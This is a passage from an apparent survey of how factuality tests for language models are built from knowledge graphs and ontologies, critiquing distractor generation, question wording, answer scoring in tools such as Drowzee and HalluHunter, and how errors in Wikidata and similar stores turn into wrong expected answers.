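| Contradiction | false | 43.5% | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| Weakening | true, but less specific | 35.1% | 36.8% | 52.3% |
| Non-entailed | unknown | 20.2% | 61.4% | 45.7% |
| Incomparable | true, but about something else | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

Only the distractors that are contradictions are proved false, and those proofs depend on the axioms being correct. About 870 of the 45,648 distractors in the Disease Ontology questions are contradictions, so at most 1.9 per cent of those questions can have three distractors that are all proved false. Pizza does much better because it has 77 disjointness axioms for 85 classes. The Disease Ontology has 26 for 9,969 classes, which gives HermiT very little basis for refuting statements.

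Weakenings and incomparable descriptions are entailed, so they are true of the class if the axioms are true. Together they make up 52.4 per cent of the distractors from the Disease Ontology. Each question has three distractors, so on average 1.6 of them are true, or 2.6 of the four options counting the correct answer. The averages for Pizza and PMDco are both about 2.1.

Non-entailed descriptions may be true or false. The one about alloy crystals is false, because pure metals have grain boundaries too. But if an ontology lists fever as a symptom of influenza but not cough, and "fever" and "cough" are siblings, operator F1 replaces "fever" with "cough". HermiT correctly finds that the ontology does not entail the result, so the statement that influenza has cough as a symptom becomes a distractor, although it is true. Treating it as a wrong answer relies on the closed-world assumption again,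 even though a reasoner has run the check.

Vaidya and colleagues might reply that test takers must choose the option that "best describes" the grain boundary, not just a true one. If the best description is the most specific true one, "exactly two" crystals is a better answer than "at least one", and the weakening is a fair distractor. Exam writers often use this convention. It would also explain why strengthenings must be excluded, since a strengthening would be a better answer than the official one.

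This defence works for weakenings if the question says "best". But the instructions to GPT-4.1 also allow questions that end in just "which of the following", and the models under test are told to reply with the letter of "the correct option", which implies that there is only one. The defence doesn't help with incomparable descriptions, which are neither more nor less specific than the official answer, but these are rare.

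When a question asks for the "best" answer, a non-entailed option can be not only true but a better answer than the official one. Suppose an ontology states only that COVID-19 is a disease caused by some virus, and that coronaviruses are a direct subclass of viruses. F3 produces the distractor "a disease caused by some coronavirus". The ontology doesn't entail it, so it stays in the test. But it is true and more specific than the official answer, so a model that knows some medicine should choose it, and would be marked wrong.

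Operator F2, which replaces classes with their ancestors, can produce a distractor in one question and the correct answer in another. Vaidya and colleagues want to extend the test by using entailed descriptions as correct answers. In a first experiment with Pizza, they used F2 to find these descriptions and got 191 additional questions.

### What the scores mean

The paper tests six models, one of them in two settings. The highest score was 76.8 per cent, by GPT-5.6 Sol on Pizza, and the lowest was 41.1 per cent, by a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 on PMDco. Random guessing would give 25 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest on all three ontologies, with 74.9 per cent on PMDco and 75.3 per cent on the Disease Ontology.

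These scores mix different kinds of error. A model may pick a contradiction, which the ontology rules out, or a weakening, which is true but too general. A non-entailed choice may reflect a gap in the model's knowledge or a true fact missing from the ontology. Vaidya and colleagues say that one purpose of the four categories is to separate these errors, but they report only overall accuracy for each ontology.

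The convention that the "best" answer is the most specific one can affect scores considerably. Suppose a model recognises every true option in the Disease Ontology questions but chooses among them at random, and that all the non-entailed options are false. With an average of 1.6 true distractors per question, it would score between about 40 and 61 per cent, depending on how they are spread over the questions. A model with perfect knowledge of the subject could thus score below GPT-5.6 Sol's 75.3 per cent simply because it didn't prefer the most specific answer. GPT-5.6 Sol's score suggests that it did prefer that answer, or else used some other clue to the intended option.

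One domain expert rated just 20 of the PMDco questions, less than 1 per cent of them. The expert's ratings averaged 3.33 out of 5, and the language model's averaged 4.0. Vaidya and colleagues argue that this supports using the model as a filter, because both averages are above the midpoint of the scale. But on a typical question the two ratings were 1.33 points apart, twice the difference between the averages, so the expert must have rated some questions higher than the model did and others much lower. The model's ratings would therefore be a poor guide to which questions the expert would reject.

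Changing the question can fix most of these problems. A weakening makes a good yes/no question with the expected answer "yes", and it can remain a distractor if the question asks for the most specific correct description. For non-entailed options, the tester can ask an expert or add disjointness axioms until the reasoner can refute the options. The tester can also give the model the relevant axioms and ask which description follows from them. Non-entailed options would then be provably wrong, since HermiT has already shown that they don't follow, but the test would no longer measure what the model knows about grain boundaries or diseases.

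## Turning a derived fact into a question and scoring the answer

The inversion rule from the first example gives the triple (Jun Hanazuka, parent of, Emi Hanazuka). To test a model on this triple, a tester has to turn it into a question, a step called verbalisation, and then judge the model's answer. Logic doesn't cover either step, so the tester can still write a bad question from a correct triple or mark a right answer wrong.

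### Templates, grammar and rewriting

A template is a sentence with gaps for the parts of a triple. Drowzee has templates for each grammatical type of relation. Its active-verb template turns (4769 Castalia, follows, 4768 Hartley), a triple about two asteroids, into "Is it true that 4769 Castalia follows 4768 Hartley?" Its noun template, which uses the verb "share", would turn the triple stating that Jun Hanazuka is a parent of Emi Hanazuka into "Is it true that Jun Hanazuka and Emi Hanazuka share parent?" That asks whether they are siblings, so the right answer changes from "yes" to "no". Li and colleagues use custom templates for relations that are hard to put into words. One written for "parent of" gives "Is Jun Hanazuka a parent of Emi Hanazuka?", and once a person has checked it, it works for every "parent of" triple in the store.

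A grammar-based generator builds the question from the relation's name. HalluHunter, the system presented in *Identifying the Achilles' Heel* (2024), uses the name's part of speech to choose between "is" and "does", and the type of entity to choose between "who", "where" and "what". From (USA, capital, Washington D.C.) it makes "Is Washington D.C. the capital of the USA?" This pattern assumes that the noun describes the object of the triple, as "capital" describes Washington D.C. But in (Jun Hanazuka, parent of, Emi Hanazuka), "parent" describes the subject. A generator that treated "parent of" like "capital" would produce "Is Emi Hanazuka the parent of Jun Hanazuka?" and mark "yes" as correct, even though Jun is the parent.

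The same pattern can change the scope of a statement. A country usually has one capital, but Emi has two parents, so "the parent" wrongly suggests that Jun is the only one. Tense is another problem, because the program can't work out the right one from a triple without dates. The present tense is harmless in HalluHunter's question "Is Corsican the native language of Napoleon?", although Napoleon died in 1821, but it changes the answer to "Is she married to him?" if the couple have divorced.

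A language model can make these questions sound more natural, but it may also add information. For example, "Is Jun Hanazuka Emi's father?" assumes Jun is a man, but Jun can be a woman's name and the store doesn't record Jun's sex.

Shared names are a problem for all three methods, because a fact store gives each person a separate identifier but a question usually contains only the name. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, found the question "What does George Wilson do for a living?" in a widely used test. George Wilson is a character in *The Great Gatsby*, another in the comic strip *Dennis the Menace*, and the name of several athletes. Adding a description solves this, but the description can reveal the answer, as "Jun Hanazuka, father of the pianist Emi Hanazuka" would, so a year of birth is safer.

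A name alone can be a clue to the answer. One of HalluHunter's multiple-choice examples asks who is a child of Donald Trump and offers Ivanka Trump, Malia Obama, Chelsea Clinton and Jennifer Gates. Someone who had heard of none of them could choose correctly by surname. Replacing one of the wrong options with Trump's niece Mary Trump would make the clue much less useful. The question about Jun and Emi has the same weakness.

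### How often rewriting changes the meaning

For *CypherBench*, Feng, Papicchio and Rahman (2024) filled templates with data from Wikidata and had language models rewrite more than 10,000 questions. A common mistake was reversing a relation, such as confusing companies that "are subsidiaries" with companies that "have subsidiaries". The researchers added three rounds of checking and revision by language models, then read all 2,488 test questions themselves.

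The error rate depends heavily on the instructions. *OMNIA* (2026) used Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, to turn 500 triples into sentences. The triples were a program's guesses at facts missing from a sample of Wikidata, so some were false. With a one-line instruction, the model changed the meaning of 38 triples (7.6 per cent), because it tended to turn false triples into sentences that seemed true. When told to convert each triple "as is", whether or not it was valid, it changed none. Zero errors in 500 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6 per cent. These errors are especially harmful in questions built on false statements, because the expected answer is still "no" after the statement has become true.

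In the tests of HalluHunter, a 2023 version of ChatGPT wrote 200 questions directly from triples, and three annotators found that 26 of them (13 per cent) did not meet expectations. Before any polishing, 98.5 per cent of the questions from the grammar-based method kept the intended meaning, although some were ungrammatical. The two figures aren't quite comparable, since a question can break an instruction without changing the meaning. HalluHunter also uses ChatGPT to polish the grammar-based questions, which corrected all 48 that had grammatical errors.

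Using a second model to check the rewrites helps only if it notices small changes. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) describes a case in which a DeepSeek model rejected an edit that only replaced "often" with "always". When the same replacement was part of a broader rewrite, the model approved it and called the shift "minor". Given a checklist, it rejected the broader rewrite too. In a review of 24 rewrites with planted changes, 20 also contained some other change in what the text asserted. These rewrites were passages, not short questions, so the figure is little evidence of how often questions go wrong. Still, the results suggest that a checking model should compare the entities, relation, scope and tense one by one instead of giving a general verdict.

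Model judges may be more reliable on short questions. For *Hallucination-R1* (2026), graduate students compared 500 paraphrases with the original questions from TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, and accepted a paraphrase only if it kept the key entities, relations, conditions and intent. Their verdicts broadly matched those of language models.

Paraphrasing can also change the meaning of answer options. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) gives the example of a question asking which two terms describe weather. A paraphrase turned the option "wind direction and amount of erosion" into "how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows". The content is the same, but the option no longer consists of two terms.

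Running a database query does not check a question's wording either. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write a question, its answer and a formal query, then ran the query on Wikidata. If the result differed from the answer, another model revised the query up to three times, and they kept the question if a revised query returned the original answer. A match shows that some query returns the answer, but not that the query means the same as the question. The researchers reviewed 300 of the finished questions by hand and judged 289 correct.

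Rewording a question can change a model's score even when the meaning stays the same. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) paraphrased six multiple-choice tests in three ways. On average, the worst paraphrase for each test lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 5.7 points and Claude Opus 4.5's by 0.4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have made it more sensitive. The paper also reports that 99.8 per cent of altered questions kept the information needed for the answer, but that figure covers typing errors and deleted, merged or split words, not paraphrases by a language model.

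### Questions with more than one right answer

A yes/no question only needs a statement that is true or false, but an open question, such as "Who is a parent of Emi Hanazuka?", needs either a single right answer or a complete list of right answers.

HalluHunter asks an open question only if the subject has a single outgoing link for the relation. For example, it can ask for the capital of China but not for a city in China, because China has many links labelled "city". For a chain of relations, the program checks every branch. Before asking where Michelle Obama's child studied, it would have to look up all her children and where each one studied. Ho and colleagues used much the same restriction in their test with Wikipedia paragraphs.

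Like their rule, this one works only if the store is complete. The store lists only Jun as Emi's parent, so a model that names her other parent is marked wrong.

In one example, HalluHunter combines the triples (Michelle Obama, spouse, Barack Obama) and (Barack Obama, educated at, Harvard University) into the question "Where was Michelle Obama's spouse educated at?" This works as a multiple-choice question because Barack Obama attended none of the other options, UCLA, Stanford and MIT. Without the options, Columbia University, Occidental College and Punahou School in Honolulu would also be correct. If the store lists all four places, the rule rejects the open question. If it lists only Harvard, the open question passes and the other three correct answers are marked wrong. The multiple-choice version could then also include a second correct option, such as Columbia, because HalluHunter takes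 wrong options from other triples with the same relation.

Applying the rules can add correct answers, such as the three birthplaces inferred for Emi, so the tester has to count the possible answers afterward.

It is safer to decide in advance which relations can have only one value. Feng and colleagues do this by hand because the store is missing data. They use the decisions to remove pointless questions, such as who is married to someone married to Rhaenyra Targaryen, a fictional queen. A tester could likewise allow open questions about a date of birth but not about where someone was educated, regardless of how many values the store contains for each.

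The alternative is to accept any answer on a list, but the list may be incomplete. In one question that Zhang and colleagues found, the task was to name an American actress known for a film in which she also acted. The only accepted answer was Lindsay Lohan, although many others, including Barbra Streisand and Angelina Jolie, would fit. A longer list would hardly help, because the question is too vague to be worth asking.

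### Matching answers

Scoring is easy for yes/no and multiple-choice questions if the model gives only a word or a letter. For open questions, the simplest method is exact match, which accepts only the stored wording. Most of its errors are right answers marked wrong. For example, Zhang and colleagues found a question about the name of the Australian dollar that accepted only "AUD", so "Australian dollar" would count as wrong.

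A list of aliases fixes many of these cases, and Wikidata records alternative names for many entities. A list will still miss some names and can accept wrong answers. For example, "Great Britain" is often a reasonable alternative to "United Kingdom", but it is a wrong answer to "What is Belfast part of?"

Text similarity scoring accepts an answer that is close enough to the expected one, either in spelling or in a numerical representation of its meaning. This allows for small variations in wording, but a wrong answer can look very similar to the right one. "North Korea" and "South Korea", for example, differ by only two letters. Correct answers can also be spelled very differently from the expected one, such as "AUD" for "Australian dollar".

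Another language model can also judge whether two answers, such as "AUD" and "Australian dollar", mean the same thing. Zhang and colleagues use a model judge only for answers that fail exact match, so it can raise the exact-match score but never lower it. The judge raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 47.4 to 57.0 per cent and reversed the ranking of two small Llama models. The final score may still be too high if the judge accepts wrong answers, or too low if it rejects right ones.

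*Identifying the Achilles' Heel* compares five matching methods on 500 answers to open questions. Human annotators judged 262 of the answers right and 238 wrong, so the true accuracy was 52.4 per cent. The counts in the table follow from each method's published precision and recall for detecting wrong answers.

| Method | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
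| Number of character edits | 89 | 2 | 35.0% |
| Shared words | 148 | 0 | 22.8% |
| Similarity of word meanings | 81 | 21 | 40.4% |
| Similarity of whole sentences | 65 | 5 | 40.4% |
| ChatGPT as judge | 0 | 82 | 68.8% |

The same answers could thus score anywhere from 23 to 69 per cent, depending on the scoring method. HalluHunter uses whole-sentence similarity, which rejected a quarter of the right answers and would have understated accuracy by 12 points. It missed only five real errors, so it is a sensible choice if people review the rejected answers afterwards, but it is a poor way to measure a model's accuracy. The judge in this comparison was a 2023 version of GPT-3.5, so a current model may well accept fewer wrong answers.

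### Drowzee's scoring

Drowzee uses yes/no questions but scores the reasoning behind the answer. It prompts the model to answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know", and then to list the knowledge it used. A program extracts triples from this list, with GPT-4 handling some of the complex responses. The program then builds one graph from these triples, with entities as nodes and relations as edges, and another from the facts behind the expected answer.

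The program then compares the two graphs using Jaccard similarity, the same calculation as for the two kinds of pneumonia in the previous section. For edges it is

J = |E_response ∩ E_truth| / |E_response ∪ E_truth|,

and the formula for nodes has the same form. Synonyms count as identical. A response passes if both similarities are at least 0.8. If only the edges fall short, Drowzee classes it as an error of inference, and if only the nodes do, as an error of knowledge. If both fall short, it belongs to both types.

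Checking the reasoning can reveal errors that a yes/no score would miss. When Li and colleagues asked Llama 2 whether General Karbyshev and Louis Bernacchi had taken part in the same war, it correctly answered "yes". But it also claimed that Karbyshev, who died in 1945, was born in 1960 and had fought in Chechnya.

The formula also penalises correct answers that include extra facts. Suppose the question is whether a parent of Emi Hanazuka was born in Japan, and the expected facts are that Emi is a child of Jun, that Jun was born in Kyoto and that Kyoto is located in Japan. A model lists all three and adds that Kyoto is a former capital of Japan. The nodes match perfectly, but the graphs share only three of four edges. The similarity is therefore 0.75, and Drowzee classes the response as an error of inference. A response can include one extra relation and still pass only if at least four are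 expected, and two extra only if at least eight are expected.

Drowzee's prompt encourages such additions. Its sample question is whether any films directed by James Cameron came out while Barack Obama was president. The sample response mentions that Cameron is famous for *Titanic* and *Terminator 2*, which is irrelevant to the answer.

The published formula can also miss serious errors. It treats two edges as identical if their relations match, regardless of which entities they connect. If a model reverses a fact and claims that Emi is a parent of Jun, its graph still has the right two nodes and the right relation, so both similarities are 1 and the claim passes. The published algorithm also does not compare the model's "yes" or "no" with the expected answer, except to identify refusals.

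The actual program may work differently. Li and colleagues also describe 0.8 as the threshold above which two triples count as equivalent in meaning, which is different from requiring two whole graphs to overlap by 80 per cent. GPT-4's answers passed on 75.3 per cent of the questions, which would be surprising if every extra fact counted against an answer.

Refusals count as correct, on the grounds that a model that admits ignorance is being honest. A model that always answered "I don't know" would therefore have a hallucination rate of zero. HalluHunter instead counts refusals as wrong, because it measures how many facts a model can recall. Either choice is defensible, but two models with the same knowledge can get very different scores if one refuses more often. Reporting right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately would avoid this.

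### Validating the scores

Li and colleagues checked the threshold on 270 responses, 30 from each of nine fields. At a threshold of 0.8, Drowzee classified all of them correctly. Li and colleagues estimate from this result that 99.6 per cent of the responses Drowzee flags are hallucinations, and repeat this figure in the 2025 paper.

The number comes from Laplace's rule of succession. If every probability of success is equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the next trial succeeds after s successes in n trials is (s + 1)/(n + 2). With 270 successes in 270 trials, this is 271/272, or 99.6 per cent.

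Laplace's estimate applies to the next case and is not a lower limit on accuracy. If the true error rate is e, the chance of 270 correct classifications in a row is (1 − e)^270. That chance falls to 5 per cent when e is about 1.1 per cent, so this is the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate. In a test of 7,200 questions, an error rate of 1.1 per cent would mean about 80 misclassified responses, compared with 26 at Laplace's estimate.

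Even this bound is too optimistic. Li and colleagues chose the threshold using the same 270 responses, so they did not test it on new data. The 99.6 per cent is also supposed to describe flagged responses, which were probably only some of the 270. If Drowzee flagged a quarter of the 270, roughly GPT-4's rate in the full test, the upper bound on the share of false alarms would be about 4.4 per cent.

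In a separate comparison, Li and colleagues ran Drowzee and four other methods on 100 cases that people had already verified.

| Method | How it checks answers | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Drowzee | similarity of triples | 100% |
| FActScore | looks up each claim in a reliable source | 97% |
| TruthfulQA | a language model trained as a judge | 89% |
| HaluEval | text matching | 85% |
| KoLA | text matching | 82% |

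Drowzee clearly did better than the last three methods on these cases, but its lead over FActScore rests on only three cases. If two equally good methods disagreed on three cases, one of them would be right on all three a quarter of the time. FActScore also checks each claim separately, so it would not mark a response down for adding that Kyoto was once the capital of Japan, an advantage this comparison doesn't measure.

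## How errors in the source reach the questions

A false premise can make the expected answer wrong, even if the rule is sound and the question is clear. A wrong expected answer is called a label error. The number of label errors depends on how many stored facts are wrong, how many premises each question has, and how many questions share a premise.

### From false premises to wrong answers

Suppose each stored fact is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others. The probability that all k premises of a question are true is then

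(1 − ε)^k.

If 2 per cent of the facts are wrong, a question with three premises has a 94.1 per cent chance (0.98³) of having only true ones. When the error rate ε is small, the chance that a question with k premises has at least one false premise is roughly kε. The table gives the exact values.

| Premises | 0.5% of facts wrong | 2% of facts wrong | 5% of facts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 2.0% | 5.0% |
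| 2 | 1.0% | 4.0% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 5.9% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 9.6% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 18.3% | 40.1% |

An unsound rule adds errors. If a rule with k premises gives a true conclusion with probability c when its premises are true, the chance that the premises and the conclusion are all true is c(1 − ε)^k. With c = 0.95 and three premises, that is 89.4 per cent. The confidence score of a mined rule is a poor substitute for c, because errors in the store already affect the score and multiplying it by (1 − ε)^k would count some of them twice.

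A false premise doesn't always produce a wrong answer. If Emi Hanazuka was born in Osaka and the store has Kyoto, the program still derives that she was born in Japan, which is true. Let q be the probability that the conclusion is true although at least one premise is false. For a sound rule, the expected answer is then right with probability

(1 − ε)^k + q[1 − (1 − ε)^k].

With q = 0.5, the 94.1 per cent rises to 97.1. The value of q is probably higher for questions about countries than about regions, since editors are more likely to confuse two nearby towns than two towns on different continents. It is also high for false statements made by swapping entities. If the store gives Emi's city of birth as Kyoto and she was really born in Nara, "no" is still the right answer to whether she was born in Osaka. Drowzee benefits less in such cases because it compares the model's reasoning with the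 stored facts, and a model that correctly names Nara as Emi's birthplace would contradict the stored city.

### One wrong link, many wrong questions

The formula assumes errors are independent, but questions from the same store share premises. In a hierarchy of places, the link from a place X to the place Y that contains it supports d × u facts, where d is the number of places at or below X and u is the number at or above Y. Each fact relates one of the d places to one of the u places.

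Suppose an editor puts a district with 200 villages in the wrong province of the right country. Then d is 201 (the district and its villages) and u is 2 (the province and the country), so the link supports 402 facts. The 201 facts about the country are still true, but the 201 about the province are false. Under the closed-world assumption, the program also treats "no" as the correct answer to whether each of these places is in its real province, which adds another 201 wrong answers.

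The fan-out of a stored fact is the number of derived questions that depend on it. Adding up the fan-outs of all the facts gives the number of questions times the average number of premises, k. The error rate weighted by fan-out, ε_w, is the share of that total that belongs to wrong facts:

ε_w = (sum of the fan-outs of wrong facts) / (sum of all fan-outs).

The share of questions with a false premise is at most k × ε_w, and is close to this limit if few questions have more than one false premise. If errors are equally common among facts with high and low fan-out, ε_w equals ε.

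For example, a store might hold facts about 10,000 people born in 500 cities, which lie in 50 regions of 5 countries. Each city is the birthplace of 20 people, and each region contains 10 cities. The test asks whether each person was born in a certain country, so it has 10,000 questions with three premises each. A birth fact has a fan-out of 1, a link from a city to its region has a fan-out of 20, and a link from a region to its country has a fan-out of 200. In each row of the table, 211 of the store's 10,550 facts (2 per cent) are wrong.

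| Wrong births | Wrong city links | Wrong region links | Questions with a false premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 211 | 0 | 0 | 2.1% |
| 200 | 10 | 1 | 5.9% |
| 201 | 0 | 10 | 21.6% |

The same error rate in the store can affect from 2 to more than 20 per cent of the questions. The middle row matches the formula because 2 per cent of the facts of each kind are wrong. But even if every fact has the same 2 per cent chance of being wrong, the formula gives only an average over many possible stores. With 50 region links, there is a 36 per cent chance that none is wrong and a 26 per cent chance that at least two are, which would affect 400 or more questions.

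Links with a high fan-out may be more reliable than others, since many people would notice an error such as Wikidata placing Kansai in Peru. Links between abstract classes get less scrutiny. Doğan and Patel-Schneider found 86,042 violations in which Wikidata places a class under two disjoint classes, and almost 10 million more among individual items. They traced the class violations to 14,480 "culprits", the most general classes at which each contradiction appears. Of these, 10,656 resulted from the mistake of classing "gene" as an abstract entity, when Wikidata also classed many kinds of gene as concrete objects. Another class, "biological sequence", had caused around 50,000 class violations until Doğan and Patel-Schneider removed one of its links.

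Some of these errors could easily lead to questions, though nobody is likely to ask a chatbot whether a gene is an abstract entity. Wikidata had "bow" as a subclass of both "gun" and "draft weapon", and "bow" had 26 subclasses of its own. Subclass inheritance would classify all of them as guns, so a test could ask whether a longbow is a gun and expect "yes".

### Error rates of fact stores

The share of false facts in a store is hard to determine. *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata* counts 76.5 million statements that editors had permanently removed by January 2021, equal to about 7 per cent of the 1.15 billion statements then in the database. Many of these removals were housekeeping, so the figure is not an error rate. More than a quarter involved duplicate entries that editors had merged, and 61.5 per cent of the removed dates were replaced by the same date in another format. Another 10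 million statements were marked as deprecated, but about 90 per cent of these used five relations, four of which were astronomical measurements.

The study also measures how often statements break Wikidata's constraints, which can be mandatory, normal or merely suggested.

| Constraint | Mandatory | Normal | Suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subject belongs to an allowed class | 0.08% | 0.76% | 20.29% |
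| The inverse statement is present | 1.99% | 2.79% | 4.55% |
| The symmetric statement is present | 0.56% | 1.25% | 6.55% |

These rates also don't measure how many facts are false. If one person's page names a spouse but the spouse's page doesn't name them back, the spouse's page may be incomplete or the first page may be wrong. A symmetry rule adds the reverse statement in either case, so if the first page was wrong, the store now has two false facts.

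Constraints also miss many errors. Of the removed statements subject to a mandatory constraint on the subject's class, only a third had violated it. The removals show that editors have trouble with the links that inheritance rules follow. They replaced 444,000 of the 935,000 removed "subclass of" links with "instance of" alone.

To estimate the share of false facts, people have to check a sample. Marchesin and Silvello (2025), in *Credible Intervals for Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation*, define a store's accuracy as the share of its triples that human annotators would judge correct. They note that partly curated stores such as YAGO, DBpedia and Wikidata rarely have an accuracy as low as 50 per cent, while fully automatic ones are often well below that. The 2 per cent error rate used above is the best that strict filtering achieved on DBpedia triples, so it is optimistic for an unfiltered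 store.

Small samples leave much uncertainty about the error rate. The usual confidence interval, the Wald interval, is unreliable for accuracies near 100 per cent and can extend past 100. Marchesin and Silvello describe the Wilson interval as more reliable. If annotators find 6 errors in 300 randomly chosen facts, the Wilson interval for the error rate runs from 0.9 to 4.3 per cent. If errors are independent, between about 3 and 12 per cent of questions with three premises would have at least one false premise.

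Using a language model as the annotator would be cheaper. *Utility-Oriented Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation with Limited Annotations* (Marchesin, Silvello and Alonso, 2024) tested this on DBpedia. The models performed about as well as low-quality human annotators and tended to overestimate accuracy.

### Audits of finished question sets

Auditing the questions themselves covers errors from every stage. Zhang and colleagues, who found the question about George Wilson's job, checked more than 1,000 questions from 16 tests based on fact stores. The sample included 300 questions from CWQ, 100 from WebQSP and 60 from most of the others. Two annotators reviewed each question separately and settled disagreements by discussion. The results for WebQSP and CWQ matter most because about 30 papers from 2023 to 2025 used at least one of these tests.

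| Test | Fact store | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| FreebaseQA | Freebase | 98.7% |
| KQA Pro | Freebase and Wikidata | 66.7% |
| WebQSP | Freebase | 52.0% |
| CWQ | Freebase | 49.3% |
| Dynamic-KGQA | YAGO | 45.0% |
| SimpleDBpediaQA | DBpedia | 43.3% |
| GrailQA | Freebase | 30.0% |

Zhang and colleagues report an average of 57 per cent across all the tests, but the rates they publish average 56. With 60 questions, the margin of error for a rate near 50 per cent is about 13 points, so the order of the middle rows could easily be due to chance.

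Some of the errors come from the source. Freebase stopped being updated in 2016, so FreebaseQA still lists Karl Lagerfeld, who died in 2019, as the current creative director of Chanel. Other errors arose when people or programs built the test. The expected answer to a question about whom Bill Clinton's daughter married is Chelsea Clinton, who is the daughter. For a question about which actor in *The Hospital* was born in the same country as Albert Einstein, the expected answer is George C. Scott, but Scott was born in the United States and Einstein in Germany. It can be hard to tell where an error was introduced. The expected answer to a question about the animals supporting the British coat of arms includes the lion but not the unicorn, which may have been missing from the source or lost later.

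Zhang and colleagues don't count each type of error, but the formula suggests that false premises explain only a minority of the errors. If each CWQ question had three premises and false premises were the only source of error, 21 per cent of the facts would have to be wrong for the share of correct questions to fall to 49.3 per cent. Each SimpleDBpediaQA question depends on a single fact, so 57 per cent of its facts would have to be wrong. Error rates that high are implausible for Freebase and DBpedia. Vague questions, incomplete lists of answers and faulty annotation are more likely causes. CWQ also extends questions from WebQSP, so it may repeat that test's mistakes.

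Zhang and colleagues' new test had a much lower error rate. They found 11 errors in 300 questions, a rate with a Wilson interval of 2.1 to 6.4 per cent. Their query check had already removed 30 per cent of the 15,451 questions the program generated.

*MQuAKE*, the test behind the earlier comparison of two copies of Wikidata, provides an unusually direct measure of fan-out. It tests knowledge editing, which means changing particular facts in a language model without retraining it. Each question follows a chain of two to four facts, and researchers deliberately change at least one of them. For example, one question asks who created the official language of the city where the games company Housemarque has its headquarters. The chain runs from Housemarque to Helsinki to Finnish, and the edit makes William Shakespeare the creator of Finnish, so the new answer is Shakespeare. Another question's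 edit changes the official language of Helsinki to Black Speech, which J. R. R. Tolkien invented. If a model receives both edits, the correct answer to the Housemarque question becomes Tolkien, but the test's answer is still Shakespeare.

Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025) audited the test for such conflicts in *MQUAKE-REMASTERED*. In the 3,000-question subset that most researchers use, 998 expected answers (33 per cent) conflict with another question's edit when all the edits are active. *DeepEdit* (2024) had reported the same number.

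An edit behaves like a false fact in a store, so the audit shows how many questions a few false facts can affect. In the full set of 9,218 questions, applying the edits of one question affected 62 others, and applying those of 100 questions affected 3,307. Those 100 questions have about 150 different edits, so each edit affected about 22 other questions on average. A false fact in a typical store would probably affect fewer questions, because MQuAKE uses only 37 common relations and the most common fifth of entities. The number affected also varies widely, and in the 3,000-question subset, the edits of the one question chosen for the same experiment affected no others.

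These conflicts are construction errors. Zhong and colleagues also found 672 questions in the subset whose wording leaves out a link in the chain. One is supposed to be about the religion of Albert Mohler's employer, but all three versions are about Mohler's own religion. The researchers did not check whether the Wikidata facts were true, so any false facts would add to these errors.

### How label errors change scores

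On yes/no questions, a label error turns a right answer into a wrong one and a wrong answer into a right one. Let a be the share of questions that a model answers correctly and λ the share with label errors. If the model is equally accurate on both kinds of question, its score is

a(1 − λ) + (1 − a)λ.

If each question uses three premises from a store in which 2 per cent of the facts are false, and every false premise makes the answer wrong, then λ, the share of questions with a wrong recorded answer, is about 6 per cent. A model that is right 95 per cent of the time then scores 0.95 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.06 = 89.6 per cent.

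| True accuracy | Score with 6% label errors | Points lost | Share of apparent mistakes that are right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 93.1% | 5.9 | 86% |
| 95% | 89.6% | 5.4 | 55% |
| 80% | 76.4% | 3.6 | 20% |
| 60% | 58.8% | 1.2 | 9% |

Scores fall the most for strong models because these models have more right answers that can be marked wrong and fewer wrong answers that might match a wrong label. Even a perfect model can't score above 94 per cent. The last column matters to anyone who studies a model's mistakes to find gaps in its knowledge. For a model that is 99 per cent accurate, six out of seven apparent mistakes are errors in the test.

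Repairing MQuAKE had a similar effect in one comparison. Zhong and colleagues tested two editing methods, MeLLo and their own GWalk, on the 3,000-question subset with a third of the questions edited. After the repairs, MeLLo's accuracy rose from 14.4 to 14.6 per cent, while GWalk's rose from 36.1 to 57.4. But on a set of questions about real changes in the world, MeLLo gained 13.5 points and GWalk 8.5. The label errors evidently affected the two methods differently, although the formula assumes that they affect all methods alike.

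A model's training data can also make that assumption false. Suppose two models each answer 95 per cent of the correctly labelled questions correctly. One is just as accurate on the mislabelled questions, so it scores 89.6 per cent. The other learned from the same faulty source and repeats all its errors, so it scores 95.3 per cent and ranks higher despite being less accurate.

A tester who knows λ can rearrange the formula to get the true accuracy, (score − λ)/(1 − 2λ). The result is only as accurate as the estimate of λ. For a score of 89.6 per cent, the true accuracy is 91.3 per cent if λ is 2 per cent, and 95 per cent if λ is 6 per cent.

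### Finding and removing bad questions

A reasoner can check the store for contradictions, and this should happen before anyone generates questions, because in classical logic a contradictory set of statements entails everything. But the reasoner can't identify which of the conflicting statements is false, and the contradiction may appear in a different part of the store from the mistake. Doğan and Patel-Schneider's query never flagged "gene", because "gene" was not also a concrete object. They found the mistake by noticing how many of the flagged classes were below "gene" in the class hierarchy.

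To remove the questions affected by a false fact, the tester needs a record of each question's premises, known as its provenance. Database researchers write provenance as a formula in which each stored fact is a variable, multiplication means that a derivation needs both facts, and addition means that either derivation is enough. Let f₁ be Emi's birth in Kyoto, f₂ Kyoto's location in Kansai, and f₃ Kansai's location in Japan. Suppose the store also has a fact f₆, that Emi was born in Kansai. The provenance of her birth in Japan is then

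f₁f₂f₃ + f₆f₃.

If an editor retracts f₂, the program sets it to 0 and the second term still supports the answer. If an editor retracts f₃, both terms become 0 and the question must be removed. Setting every variable to 1 gives the number of derivations, here two. The variables can take values from any set whose addition and multiplication follow the usual rules, even without subtraction. Mathematicians call such a structure a semiring, hence the name "provenance semirings".

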